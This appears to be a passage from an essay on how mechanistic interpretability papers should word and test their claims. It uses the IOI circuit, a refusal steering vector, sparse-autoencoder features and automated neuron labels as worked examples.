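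The checklist requires only evidence of association for the claim "X encodes Y", but "encodes" counted as top-rung language in the study. An author could therefore pass the checklist with a sentence that would have counted as a gap in the study. This inconsistency shows how hard it is to regulate verbs. It is safer to state the quantity measured and then define any verb that implies more than that.

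Lin and Liu propose that authors take five steps: say in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions in a numbered section, stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. Stressing an assumption means testing it, measuring how sensitive the result is to it, or specifying what finding would count against it. Lin and Liu sketch how this would work for the IOI study, using the assumption that the circuit includes every pathway for the task. The study's original results are enough to show that this assumption fails, because the circuit failed the hardest completeness test, so "the circuit" has to become "a circuit".

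Their rule applies only to papers that use causal vocabulary, so an author could replace "causes" with "is involved in", skip the numbered section and still leave most readers with the same impression.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens after publication. Its main example is a pair of peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks learn group operations (rules for combining elements such as rotations). A third study later found that both were partly right but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

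Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and comments on individual claims, and would develop shared guidelines from them. Software would record which results and assumptions each claim depends on, and would alert anyone following the claim if one of them turned out to be false. Variengien's comment about what the IOI test left intact is the kind of contribution they want to make easy to find. They have not yet tried the platform, and they acknowledge that it depends on attracting active users.

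They also describe an imaginary audit in which the appropriate wording depends on which output is measured. A hospital uses a model to flag possible heart attacks, and researchers claim to have found the components that make it label a case "urgent". Their evidence is that patching these components raises the probability of the word "urgent". The auditors instead measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" and find little or no effect. This can happen if, for example, the patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.30 to 0.40 and that of "non-urgent" from 0.15 to 0.20. "Urgent" is twice as likely as "non-urgent" before and after the patch, so the logit difference stays the same. The researchers can therefore say that these components raise the probability of "urgent", but not that they make the model judge the case urgent.

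### The least evidence that tests a claim

The table lists common forms of claim and, for each, the least demanding experiment it could fail. Passing that experiment does not prove the claim.

| Method | Claim | Least evidence that tests it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The model needs head h for these prompts while its other parts are intact | Ablate h with a stated replacement value | Performance does not change |
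| Ablation | Head h plays no part, even as a backup | Ablate h again after removing the heads it might replace | The second ablation does damage |
| Ablation | Head h serves this task in particular | Ablate h on other tasks as well | Other tasks suffer as much |
| Ablation | This circuit is enough for the task | Cut every edge outside it on new prompts, and do the same for random circuits of equal size | Performance collapses, or random circuits do as well |
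| Patching | This activation carries information about X that affects the output | Patch the whole activation, in both directions, between prompts that differ only in X | Neither patch has an effect |
| Patching | This head holds an instruction that works in other prompts | Copy its activation into a prompt with a different instruction, with same-answer and same-task controls | The controls do as much |
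| Steering | Vector v controls X | Add v at several strengths on new prompts | X does not change |
| Steering | The direction of v is responsible | Add vectors of equal length, made in the same way from other content | They work as well as v |
| Steering | The model represents X along v | Swap in the amount of v from other prompts and check several consequences of X | Nothing changes, or only one answer does |
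| Any | There is no other such circuit or direction | Exclude the one found and search again | The search finds another that passes the same test |

Some rows give weaker refutations than others. A null result from patching, for example, may only mean that several components hold the information jointly.

### "The IOI circuit"

Wang and colleagues' evidence supports a claim like "We replaced the output of every attention head outside this set of 26 with that head's average output over three-name sentences, and left the MLPs intact. With these replacements, GPT-2 Small kept 87% of its average logit difference between the two names on sentences from our 15 templates."

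Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads in these tests. In preliminary experiments, the model still did the task well after they removed any single MLP other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLPs after the first. So the 26 heads are sufficient only with the help of components that the circuit leaves out. They also aren't the only set of heads that scores well. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the published circuit. However, random removals showed more easily that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

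Once the paper has given the longer statement, "the IOI circuit" is a convenient name for the 26 heads. Joshi and colleagues note that "the" in such names often refers to the circuit the researchers found. A sentence saying so would remove the ambiguity.

The paper also makes a more precise claim, that the circuit works by detecting which name occurs twice. This is easy to word as a hypothesis that a test could refute. If the circuit does work this way, repeating the other name as well should confuse the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name instead. If the error rate had stayed below 1%, that would have been evidence against the hypothesis.

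This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the procedure than for its location in the model. Someone could have made the same prediction without looking inside the model, and Wang and colleagues concede that such examples could be found without knowing the circuit. To test the location, one could ablate the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "Mary". If those heads carry the misleading signal, the error rate should fall back towards 0.7%.

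### "The refusal direction"

If adding a vector makes a model refuse, Joshi and colleagues would not consider that enough evidence to conclude that the vector is the refusal mechanism, or that it will have the same effect on new jailbreaks.

A testable claim, with invented numbers, would be: "Adding this vector at layer 12 raises the refusal rate on 500 new harmless requests from 2% to 85%. The best of 20 vectors of the same length, made by the same procedure from shuffled labels, raises it to 10%." The second sentence allows the author to attribute the effect to this vector's direction rather than to any disturbance of the same size.

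The original phrase makes two further claims. "The" implies that no other direction has the same effect. Researchers could test this by searching for a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that also has that effect. If they find one, "a refusal direction" is the accurate wording.

Calling a vector "refusal" is also a claim about what it means. Such a vector often comes from contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, which differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses them. Joshi and colleagues point out that a label like this belongs to the vector together with the contrasting examples, so a paper should report both. The description "the direction that separates our harmful requests from our harmless ones" is accurate whatever the vector means.

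Before calling the vector a refusal direction, researchers need to test it on harmless requests that the model declines and harmful ones that it answers. For example, the model might decline a harmless request because it cannot open a file, or answer a harmful request that someone has disguised. If the amount of the vector is high for the disguised request and low for the harmless one, the vector tracks harmfulness, and its name should change.

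### "This feature represents X"

The claim that an activation "represents" X can't be tested until "represents" is defined. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts a definition from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding with three conditions. The activation must carry information about X, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the model treat a non-X input as X by patching in an activation from an X input.

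Bricken and colleagues tested similar conditions on a feature that responds to Arabic script. Instead of making a single claim, they made five and checked each one:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| When the feature is active, the text is Arabic script | Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of those that activate the feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly |
| When the text is Arabic script, the feature is active | Only partly: the feature misses some tokens, including a common prefix meaning "the" |
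| The feature affects the output as its label suggests | Removing it makes the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens |
| The feature is not simply a neuron | The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages |
| Other models have the feature too | A second model, trained from a different random start, has one whose activity correlates with it at 0.91 |

They also set the feature to its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, and they report that the resulting text fitted the label. This resembles the third condition, although setting a feature to its maximum is a stronger intervention than copying a value from another prompt.

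"This feature represents Arabic script" is therefore a reasonable claim for this model, but "the Arabic feature" would be too strong, because another feature specific to Arabic script responds where this one misses the prefix. The claim should also state two limits on its scope. Features in a one-layer model affect the output almost directly, so their effects are easier to check than in a deep network. Bricken and colleagues chose features that were easy to test, so the results do not describe a typical feature.

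A label can score well and still fail these separate checks, as Huang and colleagues found. They sampled 300 neurons whose GPT-4 labels had scored at least 0.8 out of 1, which put them in the top 0.6% of roughly 300,000 labelled neurons. On average, the neurons activated on only 64% of the phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered only half of the phrases that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. When Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts, they found no evidence that the neurons affected the output as their labels implied.

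The original score could be high because it was based on ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The strongest passages all contain "2000". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score although half of what it covers is wrong. Writing test sentences about 2001 would expose the mistake.

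### Do careful claims say too little?

The rewritten claims are cautious, but they can still be tested. The one about refusal specifies an 85% refusal rate and a limit on what the controls can do, so it could turn out to be false in several ways. It covers fewer situations than a claim about "the refusal direction" but is more specific about each. Some claims are too cautious to be interesting, such as "The model may use something like a refusal direction," which almost no result would contradict.

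The objection is stronger when it concerns scope. Hardly anyone cares about 15 sentence templates for their own sake; people read about GPT-2 Small because they hope to learn about language models in general. Wang and colleagues compare their study to biologists' work on model organisms, which is valuable beyond the species studied. But a claim about models in general needs its own evidence. In Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, a few heads again had most of the direct influence on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the names. A paper can discuss the general claim as long as it makes clear which claim it has tested.

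An author can publish a more precise claim than the evidence supports if it is labelled as a hypothesis, placed next to the narrower finding, and accompanied by the result that would refute it. This addresses another objection, that bold conjectures drive research and that a field in which everyone claimed only what they had shown would stagnate. The approach follows from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's description of interpretability as a science of conjectures and refutations, which encourages bold claims provided that they can fail. They make falsifiability part of their definition of a mechanistic explanation. Bricken and colleagues' claim that other models share the Arabic feature was bold and could have failed, since a second model without such a feature would have counted against it.

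Some useful conjectures cannot meet this standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which is that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when they generalise. If researchers failed to understand a network, a defender could always reply that someone might succeed later. Such a principle can still be a good reason to keep looking, but papers should present it as a working assumption and should not treat any single experiment as confirming it.

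Some researchers also worry that it is too early for standards or that methods change too fast. The worry has some merit, since a standard written in 2022 might well have required the test that Wang and colleagues used, which later work found too lenient about the connections between heads. Lan and colleagues reply that patching and steering have lasted even as their details have changed, and they want guidelines that researchers can revise at any time. Norms about reporting are also less likely to become obsolete than norms about method, because a paper that states its replacement value remains useful after opinion about the best value has changed.

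The most serious worry is that disclosure will become routine, with a sentence such as "We assume that patching does not activate parallel pathways" copied unchanged into hundreds of papers. Lin and Liu respond that reviewers should learn to distinguish substantive disclosures from perfunctory ones, but their own coders often disagreed about what counted as disclosure at all, so reviewers would probably disagree too. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and would treat the checklist as only one part of an evaluation.

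A statement of what result would refute a claim is harder to turn into boilerplate, because it has to name the study's components, prompts and readout. For example, an author couldn't paste this sentence into a paper about another model: "If ablating heads 3 and 7 together lowers the logit difference by more than the sum of their separate effects, our claim that they work independently is wrong." A reviewer doesn't have to judge whether the sentence is sincere, and anyone with the model's weights can run the experiment.
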